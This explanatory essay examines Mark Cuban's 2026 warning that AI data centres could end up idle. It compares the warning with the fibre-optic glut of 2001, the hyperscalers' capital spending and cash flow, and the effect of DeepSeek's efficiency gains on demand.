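# Mark Cuban's warning that AI data centres could end up unused

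## What Mark Cuban said and what the companies are spending

In July 2026 Mark Cuban, an American investor who made his fortune in the first internet boom, warned that many of the data centres being built for artificial intelligence could end up unused. He said on the podcast *All-In* that if AI comes to need much less power for the same work, many of them will be "turned into pickleball courts". He expected venture capital, private equity and other funds to take the losses, and most Americans to feel little effect. His predictions about unused data centres and about who would bear the losses could each prove right without the other.

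A data centre is a building full of computers with its own power supply and cooling. An AI data centre mostly holds graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Companies measure and price inference in tokens, units of text about as long as a word or part of one. The few companies that build on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are smaller, younger firms that rent out AI chips, which they usually buy with borrowed money. Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates from the October results of four of the five hyperscalers (all but Oracle) that together they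 plan between $720 billion and $740 billion of capex for 2026.

### The interview

Cuban got out of the dot-com bubble in time. He started AudioNet, an early streaming company that became Broadcast.com, and sold it to Yahoo. To protect his Yahoo shares, he wanted a collar, a contract that gives up part of any further gain in exchange for a limit on losses. Until he could get one, he had Goldman Sachs put together an index of internet stocks he thought were bad, and he bet against it. The bet cost him tens of millions of dollars, which he says he made back. He bought the Dallas Mavericks basketball team for $285 million in 2000 and sold his majority stake in 2023. According to Hong (2026), in *Mark Cuban’s Las Vegas A’s investment is his ‘Sports 2.0’ Dallas Mavericks*, he is now also part of a new $750 million private equity fund that buys stakes in sports teams.

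Jason Calacanis, a venture investor and one of the podcast's hosts, interviewed Cuban before an audience. The episode, All-In's *Mark Cuban on the AI Bubble* (2026), came out on 20 July, and the podcast's account posted a clip of the data-centre passage on 27 July. Two days later the hedge fund manager Doug Kass included it in *More Tales From Nvidia* (Kass, 2026), part of his market diary. The episode's machine-made transcript contains errors. For example, Cuban seems to stumble over whether Google and Meta are borrowing millions or billions, while the text posted with the clip reads "hundreds of billions".

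Pickleball is a paddle game played on a court much smaller than a tennis court. It has grown so fast in the United States that operators have put courts in empty shops and warehouses, and a data centre without its computers is a similarly large building with a flat floor. Cuban also has a personal reason to use pickleball as his example. Major League Pickleball's *DALLAS FLASH PICKLEBALL CLUB* page lists him among the people who formed the Dallas team in 2023, with the basketball player Dirk Nowitzki and the tennis player John Isner. CBS News' *Dallas Flash shines in Major League Pickleball, hosts playoff games this weekend* named him as a co-owner. Neither page shows whether he still holds his share in 2026.

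### How the argument runs

Cuban made his argument loosely and out of order, beginning with the money. He said the market leaders spend all their cash flow on capital projects and then borrow more, which he called "planning for perfection". They are committing tens of billions of dollars for 10 or 20 years ahead, and "nobody can predict that" far. They do it because they expect AI use to grow along with the capacity they build.

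He agrees with them that use will grow, saying "It'll just scale like everybody expects." But he thinks engineers will make breakthroughs that get more work out of each dollar and each watt, and that the world will then need fewer data centres than the companies have built. He compared this to fibre-optic cable around 2000, when better equipment multiplied what each line could carry until "there wasn't a fiber problem anymore". Calacanis added that buyers later picked up dark fibre, cable that carries no traffic, for pennies on the dollar. Calacanis also made a remark about bonds, which is easy to attribute to Cuban because it falls in the middle of Cuban's own remarks about borrowing. The length of the bonds is garbled in the transcript.

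The host asked whether the joke meant that the buildings would fail because their owners could not get the power turned on. Cuban said no, or not only that. A finished building can sit unused while it waits for a grid connection, even when plenty of customers want to use it. Cuban was warning about buildings that have power but no computing work to do.

If the use of AI grows by a factor *g* and the work done per watt grows by a factor *e*, the power that AI needs grows by *g*/*e*. For example, if use rose tenfold and efficiency fivefold, AI would need only twice as much power, and an industry that had quadrupled its capacity would have half of it idle. With no gain in efficiency, the same industry would have less than half the capacity it needed. Cuban can therefore be right that use will soar and that data centres will empty, provided efficiency improves fast enough and the builders have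 not allowed for it. However, *g* may depend on *e*, because people find more uses for computing when it gets cheaper.

The risk also depends on which kind of efficiency improves. Cuban spoke of a "price performance curve", and price-performance is how much computing work a given sum of money buys. But a chip that costs half as much and draws the same power does not reduce the need for buildings, because power and cooling limit how many chips each building can hold. To reduce that need, chips have to do more work per watt, which is presumably why Cuban also mentioned power requirements. Even then, owners can replace old chips with new ones, so the buildings most at risk would be those that nobody thinks worth refitting.

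Cuban's claim is conditional and vague. He said "a lot" of data centres, but gave no number, share or date. Strictly speaking, no number of busy data centres in 2026 could refute it. But he plainly expects the condition to be met. A moment later he asked how AI could fail to get the same improvements that fibre had, which makes his remark closer to a forecast than a hypothesis.

In the same interview, Cuban described another problem that could leave data centres unused, though he did not draw that conclusion himself. He told Calacanis that AI has turned out "a lot harder to implement than anybody expected", citing the engineers Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are sending into their customers' offices to make it work, 6,000 people in Microsoft's case. If AI were as capable as its makers claim, he argued, a customer could simply ask it how to install itself. If he is right about the difficulty,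 *g* might also be lower than expected, and the surplus would come without any breakthrough.

### Who he thinks would lose

Calacanis had opened by asking whether this was a bubble like the last one, and Cuban thought it was not. In the late 1990s, companies with no revenue went public, their shares rose 50 or 100 per cent, and cab drivers talked about them. "You don't see that at all today," he said. This time the money is private, so he thought a crash would spare most people in the United States. But it could ruin many venture capitalists, private equity firms and other funds, because they are "going all in".

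He said the funds have piled in because their managers are competing with one another. A manager at a brokerage once had to beat the market index, he said, but now has to beat a rival fund that is all in on Anthropic and celebrating its gains on SpaceX, or clients' money will stop coming in. He added that private credit, which is loans made by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, already had a problem because investors were asking for their money back. He seems to have named Blue Owl Capital, a large private credit firm, though the transcript garbles the name.

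Not all of his own examples fit. The borrowers he named, Google and Meta, are public companies, and a great many Americans own them through pension and index funds. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day in October after disappointing results, erasing $500 billion of market value. Slower growth in the search business contributed substantially to that fall. Idle computers did not cause it, but it gives an idea of how exposed ordinary savers are to one of these companies.

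### An investor in AI, and a critic of OpenAI

Cuban is still enthusiastic about AI itself, which he told Calacanis is "the most impactful technology that we've ever seen and may ever see". He has money in Lovable, whose users build software by describing what they want; Synthesia, which makes AI video and where he says he was the first investor; OpenEvidence, a medical service; and the company that the researcher Yann LeCun founded to build models of the physical world. These firms mostly buy computing power or access to models. A glut would lower their costs, so Cuban would not be among the people it hurt most. He is therefore not a neutral party, though that is no evidence against his forecast.

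Cuban had made a harsher version of the case three months earlier. On the *Big Technology Podcast* of 29 April, in the interview transcribed as StationLM's *Mark Cuban* (2026), Alex Kantrowitz asked him what return could justify the plans of OpenAI, which had just raised $110 billion and meant to spend more than a trillion on infrastructure. "They'll never get it," Cuban said, and he accused OpenAI of "shitting away" the money. He argued, as he would again in July, that processing would get faster and cheaper sooner than people expected. His other reason was competition. He said nobody knows yet whether AI models will be a business like web search, where one company takes nearly everything, or like video streaming, with a leader and several others that make some money. Three or four winners might work, he said, but with more than that, a developer has "just spent a trillion dollars to be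 an app". He contrasted this with Apple, which has spent almost nothing and can plug other companies' models into its phones. He granted that OpenAI had little choice, since a company that stops going all in can no longer raise money.

Cuban's April and July forecasts are in tension. In April he said the companies would never spend the huge sums they were announcing ("It's not going to happen"). In July he worried that they would finish data centres that then went unused. If the April forecast is right, fewer data centres will be built that could end up unused. The companies' budgets since then fit the July forecast better.

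In a June post, Cuban wrote that the fight against data centres "has nothing to do with data centers" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Everyone agrees that you hate AI, but only Mark Cuban sees why*). He suggested to Calacanis that local opposition might even be protecting the companies, presumably from building too much.

### What the hyperscalers are spending

Cuban did not exaggerate the scale of the spending. Amazon spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). That spending includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for AI data centres. Alphabet's spending is more than doubling. Quarterly figures in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) imply that it spent about $91 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend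 $195–205 billion in 2026. The table gives Fitzgerald's figures for the four companies, with Microsoft's quarter from Chittum. Amazon's quarter includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
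| Microsoft | $45.2bn | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |

Together the four companies spent over $210 billion in three months, 84 per cent more than a year before. In the whole of 2024 they spent about $250 billion. For 2027 Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". None of the four has given a figure for that year, but Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

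The only cut in the table's final column is Microsoft's. In July the company planned to spend $175 billion, and in October it reduced that by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity to it. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," said its finance chief, Amy Hood. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. Both executives were speaking to shareholders and have an interest in reporting strong demand, but the sales figures support what they said. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported that revenue at its cloud business, AWS, rose 39 per cent from a year earlier, and that the number of tokens passing through Bedrock, its inference service, grew nearly seventeenfold. Utilisation (the share of available capacity that is doing work) does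 not look like a problem for the largest builders so far, but Cuban's warning was about what happens after the breakthroughs.

Meta expects breakthroughs too. It told investors in October that its AI model Muse takes a great deal of computing to run, and that it expected to improve the model's cost efficiency "by more than 10x in the next year". It thought further rapid gains were highly likely over the few years after that. This is very close to Cuban's condition, yet Meta is raising its budget. Meta concludes that Muse will become highly profitable, while Cuban would conclude that Meta may need fewer buildings. They differ over how much more people will use Muse once it costs a tenth as much to run.

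Cuban's figure of tens of billions is far too low for a company like Alphabet, but it is less clear whether his "10, 20 years" is right. By the end of September, Alphabet had signed purchase commitments of $924 billion, for computing capacity, energy and inventory among other things, and had another $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The total is $1.08 trillion. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, noted from the company's filing that some of this runs past 2031, which could mean six years or twenty.

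The assets Alphabet buys outright have very different lifetimes. About 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the quarter went on servers and networking gear, whose cost it generally spreads over six years in its accounts. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, whose cost it spreads over seven to 40 years. If a breakthrough came in 2035, most of this year's chips would already be written off, but many of this year's buildings would have decades left. A breakthrough in 2028 would come before either was fully written off.

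### Cash flow and borrowing

Cuban also said that the leaders spend all their cash flow and then borrow more. This can be checked against free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending. Alphabet brought in $42.3 billion from operations from July to September and spent $51.4 billion on capital projects, a shortfall of $9.1 billion. Its free cash flow had also been negative in the previous quarter, which ended three weeks before the episode came out, so Cuban was right about Google.

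The quarter's figures make his case look somewhat stronger than it is. Rijo attributed the weak cash figure largely to working capital, as stocks of equipment, tax payments and unpaid customer bills absorbed $17.4 billion. Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operations generated $127.1 billion and its capital spending was $132 billion, a much smaller gap. Amazon's position is worse. In the twelve months to September, its operations generated $168.3 billion, but it spent about $1.25 on property and equipment for each of those dollars, leaving free cash flow at minus $42.4 billion. Amazon had reported positive free cash flow of $11.2 billion for calendar 2025.

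Meta's free cash flow was also negative in the third quarter, but Microsoft's was not. Over twelve months, the four together still had $62.4 billion left after capital spending, by Fitzgerald's count, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. So "all their cash flow" is true of some of the leaders but not yet of the group. If spending rises in 2027 as the companies say it will, they will need much more cash from operations to keep the group's total above zero.

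Profits barely reflect this. Alphabet made $26.2 billion for its shareholders in the quarter in which it ran short of cash, because it deducts the cost of a new server from profit gradually, over the server's useful life. It deducted $8.4 billion for depreciation of property and equipment that quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on new assets. The rest will reduce profits in later years, whether or not the machines are busy. If Alphabet decided that a data centre was permanently useless, it would have to write off much of the remaining cost at once.

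Alphabet raised much more than it needed to cover the gap, selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, and it bought back no stock. At that pace, Alphabet alone would issue about $115 billion of debt in a year. Cuban's figure of "hundreds of billions" is therefore believable for the group, though he offered no evidence for it.

Amazon's investors were uneasy about the cash and pressed Jassy on it in October. He told them, "We can fund this plan." He conceded that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but said the opportunity would not last that long.

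## The fibre-optic glut of 2001, Cuban's precedent

Telecoms companies in the late 1990s also expected demand to fill whatever they built. An optical fibre is a hair-thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of laser light, and one cable can hold hundreds of them. After Congress opened the American telephone market to more competition in 1996, companies raised billions of dollars to lay cable, often between the same big cities. Qwest buried it beside railway lines, and Williams Communications threaded it through old gas pipelines. Level 3 buried rows of empty tubes along its routes so it could pull more fibre through later. Global Crossing laid cable under the Atlantic and the Pacific.

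Most of the cost of a fibre-optic route comes from digging the trench and getting permission to cross the land. Extra strands add little, so it made sense for a company to lay many more than it needed at the time, but less sense for several companies to do so on the same route while counting on the same customers.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The companies building fibre networks justified the construction with a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. People at UUNET, one of the largest carriers of that traffic, made the claim in the late 1990s. UUNET belonged to WorldCom, a telephone company that had grown by buying its rivals. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in a 1998 report. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold in a year and more than 300,000-fold in five years.

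In *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs instead estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year, which comes to roughly a 32-fold increase over five years. They also found that the public internet was still far smaller than the voice telephone network, so its growth at first added little to the total traffic that cables had to carry. They expected data to overtake voice in the United States around 2002.

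It was hard to check either figure. Until 1995 the government-funded backbone, NSFNET, published statistics on its traffic. Private carriers then took over and mostly did not publish theirs. A presentation by CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, describes the period after NSFNET closed as one with "no real data". Coffman and Odlyzko had to estimate traffic from scattered evidence, such as network capacity and how heavily carriers used it. They concluded that traffic had doubled yearly in the early 1990s, had grown much faster for a while in 1995 and 1996, and had gone back to doubling yearly by 1997. So the 100-day figure may have been fairly accurate during that short burst, and people kept quoting it after growth slowed.

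Internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months for long. Six years at that rate would have multiplied it by about 17 million, and the backbone would then have needed more than 600,000 coast-to-coast links of 2.5 gigabits per second, far more than all the fibre in the ground could carry.

Odlyzko (2010) later asked engineers on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) what they remembered. One who had been active in 2000 replied that traffic had not grown 12.55-fold a year, "or anything even close to that". Another recalled that traffic at the large carriers he had seen doubled every nine to 14 months. He thought a brief tenfold jump was possible sometime between 1996 and 1998, when carriers replaced their overloaded 45-megabit lines and held-back traffic came through. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, remembered hearing the company's chief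 scientist, Mike O'Dell, present the 100-day figure, but she objected that one company's traffic was not the same as the internet's (NANOG, 2010). The engineers were recalling events from a decade or more earlier, but their accounts fit Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates well.

Coffman and Odlyzko published their correction in October 1998, early enough to be useful because companies were still raising money. Odlyzko tried again in an essay in November 2000, when telecoms shares were already falling. The essay, which Farber (2000) forwarded to his mailing list in *Internet Growth*, described the real growth rate as "considerably less than the much-ballyhooed doubling every 3 or 4 months", but still unprecedented.

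### How one strand came to carry many signals

In the early 1990s a strand of fibre on a long route normally carried one signal. A laser at one end sent pulses of light carrying at most about 2.5 billion bits a second. The light faded as it travelled, so every few dozen kilometres a regenerator turned it into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it out again from another laser. To carry a second signal, a company needed a second strand and a second chain of regenerators.

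Wavelength-division multiplexing sends many signals down the same strand by giving each one its own colour of infrared light. Each stream of data drives a separate laser, tuned to a slightly different wavelength from its neighbours. A multiplexer, which works like a prism in reverse, merges the colours into one beam, where they barely interfere with one another. When the beam weakens, it passes through an optical amplifier, a length of fibre containing the element erbium. A second laser feeds energy into the erbium, which transfers it to the passing light. This strengthens all the colours at once, so one amplifier can replace a whole rack of regenerators. At the far end, a demultiplexer separates the colours again, and a detector reads each one.

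A cable's capacity is the number of strands in use, times the number of wavelengths on each strand, times the bits per second on each wavelength. The first widely sold multi-wavelength system, which Ciena supplied to the telephone company Sprint in 1996, put 16 wavelengths on a strand at 2.5 gigabits per second each, for a total of 40 gigabits per second. By about 2000, manufacturers were offering 160 wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each. That is 1,600 gigabits per second, 640 times what the same strand had carried with a single 2.5-gigabit signal. To get this increase, a cable's owner had to change the equipment at the ends and along the route, but did not have to lay new cable.

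As with power and AI, the number of strands needed grows by *g*/*e*, here traffic growth divided by growth in capacity per strand. With traffic up 32-fold in five years and capacity per strand up 640-fold, the industry would have needed only a twentieth of the strands it started with. If traffic had instead grown 300,000-fold, it would have needed nearly 500 times as many. Real networks did not put the best equipment on every route, so neither result describes what happened, but the gap between them gives an idea of how much the wrong figure for traffic growth mattered.

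Cuban describes the mechanism correctly, but his timing is a little off, because the breakthrough came before the companies had built their networks. Sprint was installing Ciena's equipment in 1996, when the boom had barely started, and the new builders bought such equipment themselves. They knew that each strand would carry far more, but laid the cable anyway because they thought traffic would grow even faster. This makes the precedent more relevant to Meta, which is raising its budget while expecting large efficiency gains. Meta may be right about demand, but the fibre builders' experience is a reason to check the forecast of *g* at least as carefully as that of *e*.

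### Empty cable and falling prices

According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet*, the crash came when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded the traffic. Estimates from 2001 and 2002 put the share of American long-distance fibre capacity in use at less than 3 per cent.

That figure makes the waste look worse than it was. Suppose a company lights one strand in ten and uses one in ten of the possible wavelengths on that strand. It is using 1 per cent of its potential capacity, but it has not wasted 99 per cent of its money, since it would have had to dig the trench for even one strand. An empty data centre is a bigger loss in proportion, because a spare building full of chips adds far more to the cost of a project than the few per cent that spare strands add.

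Falling prices hurt the builders more than unused fibre did. On the busiest routes, the wholesale price of a circuit fell by around 90 per cent within a few years. Traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, but at a tenth of the price it brings in 20 per cent less revenue. Companies that had borrowed expecting revenue to rise still owed the same interest. Builders could therefore fail even though internet use grew about as fast as the best estimates had predicted.

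In July 2002 WorldCom, owing about $41 billion, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Its shareholders, whose stock had been worth roughly $180 billion at its peak in 1999, received nothing in the reorganisation. Most holders of WorldCom's own bonds received new bonds and shares worth about 36 cents for each dollar they had lent. Investors later recovered more than $6 billion by suing the banks that had sold the bonds, among others. WorldCom's collapse can't be attributed to the glut alone, because its managers had committed an accounting fraud of about $11 billion, largely by understating the fees it owed other carriers or recording them as capital spending.

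Global Crossing's lenders did much worse. The company, worth nearly $50 billion at its peak, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. ST Telemedia, owned by the Singapore government's investment arm, paid $250 million for 61.5 per cent of the reorganised business. The creditors got the other 38.5 per cent, worth about $157 million at the same price, plus $200 million in new notes and roughly $300 million in cash. Averaged over everything the company owed, they recovered about five cents on the dollar, and shareholders again got nothing.

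### Who bought the dark fibre

Calacanis's remark about pennies on the dollar is accurate. In 2004 VSNL, the Tata group's Indian telecoms company, agreed to pay $130 million for an undersea network that had cost Tyco more than $2 billion. Google began acquiring unused fibre in the United States in the mid-2000s to connect its data centres, and a group of American universities leased strands to build a research network. Level 3 nearly failed, but it went on to buy several weakened rivals and in 2011 took over Global Crossing in a deal worth about $3 billion including debt.

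It is hard to say when the glut ended. Coffman and Odlyzko thought supply and demand might be in rough balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling. On some busy routes, streaming video had taken up much of the spare capacity by the end of the 2000s. But the equipment kept improving, so owners could often add wavelengths to a lit strand instead of lighting another. Some tubes stayed empty for more than 20 years. Lumen, which now owns the networks Qwest and Level 3 built, has been pulling new cable through old tubes since 2024 to connect AI data centres for the hyperscalers.

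### Glass, buildings and chips

Buyers of dark fibre in 2003 could wait years to use it, because buried fibre loses little of its usefulness over a decade. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimated that about two-thirds of the cost of an AI training campus goes on computing equipment and one-third on the buildings and their power supply. Chips age within years, so after a decade-long glut those in an idle data centre would be worth little, and most of the money spent on it would be lost. A later buyer could still get the building and power connection cheaply.

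The short life of chips also makes a glut easier to end. Companies with too many could stop ordering and let the old ones wear out, which wouldn't work for surplus cable. The buildings are more like the cable, since owners can install better equipment in them as it becomes available. Those upgrades would help keep existing buildings in use but reduce the need for new ones.

Data centres also differ from fibre in how easily they can be upgraded. Fibre laid in the 1990s could usually work with new lasers, but Van Nieuwerburgh pointed out that many existing data centres cannot hold modern AI equipment without extensive refitting, because it draws so much more power in the same space. If power demand keeps rising this way, some of today's AI data centres could be obsolete while the industry is still short of capacity. Those centres would be more likely than new buildings with a large power supply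 to become pickleball courts.

Another difference is that most of the fibre was dark from the day the companies laid it, whereas Amazon and Microsoft report that they cannot install capacity fast enough. This is evidence against a glut in 2026, but it is not much of a guide to 2030. Carriers were short of capacity in the mid-1990s too, which is why traffic jumped when they upgraded their lines. Amazon's figure for the growth of tokens on Bedrock also needs the caution that Yu urged about UUNET. It may be accurate and still be a poor guide to the whole industry, because it counts one company's traffic on one service over one year.

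### Cash flow and the Federal Reserve's comparison

Many of the fibre builders had few customers and paid for their networks with money from lenders and investors. The hyperscalers have large, profitable businesses in advertising, software, retail and cloud computing, so they could lose a lot of money on data centres without going bankrupt. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the largest AI builders will end up like Global Crossing.

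The Federal Reserve compared the two booms in its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report, published on 13 November 2026. The report included a section on borrowing for data centres, which none of the previous five editions had, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. The Fed thought the current boom might soon outpace the 1990s telecoms boom in cash spent on capital investment, according to the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社's *美联储重磅报告：“AI热”正推高资产估值* (2026)). But it stressed that, until this year, strong cash flows had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow, as reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

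The hyperscalers' advantage is shrinking. Van Nieuwerburgh projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Fitzgerald's count left four of them with cash to spare over the twelve months to September, but both can be right because Van Nieuwerburgh included Oracle and projected all of 2026, when spending was still rising. A November paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covered in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026), found that the data-centre builders' investment nearly matched their operating cash flow and that they were relying more on debt.

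The AI boom is also larger. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the American build-out would cost an average of 3.63 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. He put the internet and fibre boom at about 1.1 per cent, according to 许超's article *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. The AI figure assumes that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which they may not. Four of the hyperscalers plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2 per cent of American GDP in 2026, about twice the average for the fibre years, though part of that money goes abroad.

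Neoclouds and the companies set up to own single projects lack a hyperscaler's income and depend much more on borrowed money, as the fibre builders did. They could fail even with every chip in use. Brian Judge argued at interest.co.nz, a New Zealand finance site, that a data centre can be heavily used and still not produce enough cash to service its owner's debts, because the repayments are fixed and the revenue is not. The fibre builders had this problem when traffic doubled but prices fell faster.

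## DeepSeek in 2025 and what cheaper AI does to demand

Cheaper AI alarmed investors a year and a half before Cuban's interview. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres, lost about $600 billion in market value, as McKenna reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (2025). No company had ever lost so much in a day on the American stock market. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose new models came close to the best American ones and seemed to have cost very little to make. They reasoned that if AI could be that cheap, the world might need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

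### How DeepSeek saved computing

DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December 2024 and R1, which is built on V3, on 20 January 2025. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several ways of getting more work out of each chip. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Many of these are divided into groups called experts, and the model uses only a few groups for each token. Each token therefore uses about 37 billion parameters, or 5.5 per cent of the total. The rest take up memory but need no calculation for that token.

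DeepSeek also saved memory. A model uses all the earlier words to write the next one, and it stores a set of numbers for each to avoid recalculating them. In long conversations, these numbers fill the chip's memory and limit how many people it can serve at once. V3 stores a compressed version instead. For much of the training, DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and it scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. This scheduling was especially useful because DeepSeek trained on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export rules.

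R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers began with an experimental version that learned by trial and error. It attempted each problem 16 times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful kinds of attempt more likely. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, with hundreds or thousands of tokens of working. R1 therefore needed more computing per question than V3 did, so it was a weak reason to expect a surplus of chips.

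### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for the cost of training V3 alarmed investors. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That amount of computing takes about 57 days on its cluster of 2,048 GPUs.

The same report says that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or the trial runs in which DeepSeek tested its designs and data. It also excludes salaries and, because it is based on hourly rent, the upfront cost of setting up such a cluster. The chips alone would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. DeepSeek later put the extra training for R1 at about $294,000, on the same basis. The company had been open about what it was counting, but many people compared the result with American companies' total spending.

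Cuban's argument depends more on the cost of running a model than on the cost of one training run, because a popular model answers requests all day. DeepSeek planned to charge other firms less than a tenth of Anthropic's price for its Claude model, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*. A low price can reflect a thin profit margin as well as efficient computing, so the efficiency gain may have been less than tenfold.

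### Nadella and the Jevons paradox

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded on the day of the sell-off with a post that began "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that as AI became more efficient its use would "skyrocket", making it "a commodity we just can't get enough of" (Fortune, 2025). Two days later he told investors that it was "all good news", as Dyos reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella thinks the DeepSeek drama is ‘all good news’* (2025). Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres, so he had good reason to want investors to believe this.

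The paradox goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more efficiently would increase the total amount burned. One of his examples was the Scottish iron industry, where the coal needed for a ton of iron fell by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, yet total coal use rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. But Britain was also building railways and steamships in those years, and would have wanted more iron even at the old price. To show that efficiency caused the rise in coal use, Jevons would have had to separate the demand created by cheaper iron from the demand that would have grown anyway, and the same problem comes up with AI.

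The hyperscalers did not cut back after DeepSeek. Meta had announced a budget of $60–65 billion three days before the sell-off. In early February, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion. All three spent more than they had announced, with Meta spending about $72 billion, and their plans for 2026 are far larger. Their continued spending doesn't prove Nadella right, since fibre builders kept building too. Better evidence is that Microsoft and Amazon were still short of capacity in October 2026, 21 months after the sell-off. Total demand had grown at least as fast as they could add capacity, even though DeepSeek's methods were public and other developers could copy them.

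### How much demand has to respond

The earlier formula for power, growth in use divided by growth in efficiency, treated the two as separate. To connect them, suppose AI becomes *k* times as efficient and its price falls by the same factor. Suppose also that use would have grown by a factor *G* even at the old price. The price elasticity of demand, written here as *n*, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If *n* stays constant, the lower price multiplies use by *k*ⁿ, so

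growth in use = *G* × *k*ⁿ

Each unit of work now takes only 1/*k* as much power, so

growth in power needed = *G* × *k*ⁿ ÷ *k* = *G* × *k*ⁿ⁻¹

When *n* is below 1, efficiency reduces the need for power. When *n* is above 1, efficiency increases it, which is the Jevons paradox.

Take a tenfold gain in efficiency, use that would have doubled anyway, and companies that have tripled their capacity. The outcome depends heavily on *n*:

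| Elasticity (*n*) | Growth in use | Growth in power needed | Result if capacity has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10-fold | none | two-thirds of capacity idle |
| 1 | 20-fold | 2-fold | one-third idle |
| 1.18 | 30-fold | 3-fold | just enough |
| 1.3 | 40-fold | 4-fold | a quarter of demand unmet |

In the top row, people use ten times as much AI, but most of the data centres are still idle. The table also shows that Cuban could be right about the glut even if Nadella is right about the paradox. With *n* at 1.1, efficiency raises the total need for power only about 2.5-fold, leaving a sixth of the capacity idle. The elasticity needed to fill every data centre depends on how far the companies have built ahead of *G*.

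On these assumptions, customers' spending on AI changes by the same factor as the power, because the price per unit has also fallen to 1/*k*. In the top row, the industry has tripled its capacity but its revenue is no higher than before. A lender might do better to watch revenue than the token counts that companies like to report.

The calculation makes several simplifications:

- *n* may not stay constant over a tenfold fall in price. The first cuts might open up many new uses and later ones very few.
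- Use takes time to respond. Companies can install better software in weeks, but a customer may need years to reorganise work around cheaper AI, so there could be a temporary glut even if *n* is high.
- Much of the computing goes into training new models. Developers decide how much of that to do according to their budgets and rivals, not the price of a token.
- Builders can react. If they see demand falling short, they can cancel projects before capacity triples.

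The assumption that price and efficiency change by the same factor is probably the weakest. If efficiency improves tenfold but sellers cut prices only fivefold, the need for power grows just 1.6-fold even with *n* at 1.3, and almost half of the tripled capacity is idle. Sellers would then be under pressure to cut prices further. Alternatively, cheaper chips or a price war might cut prices tenfold while efficiency improves only threefold. The need for power would then grow 3.3-fold even with *n* at 0.7, and there would be a shortage.

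### What is known about elasticity

Nobody has a good estimate of *n* for AI as a whole. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It found demand inelastic overall, meaning that *n* is below 1, which favours Cuban. Businesses paid high prices for models they trusted with important work, and many nearly free models attracted little use. But it also found some evidence of the Jevons paradox, as people ran certain very cheap, fast models on many more tasks and used more tokens in total.

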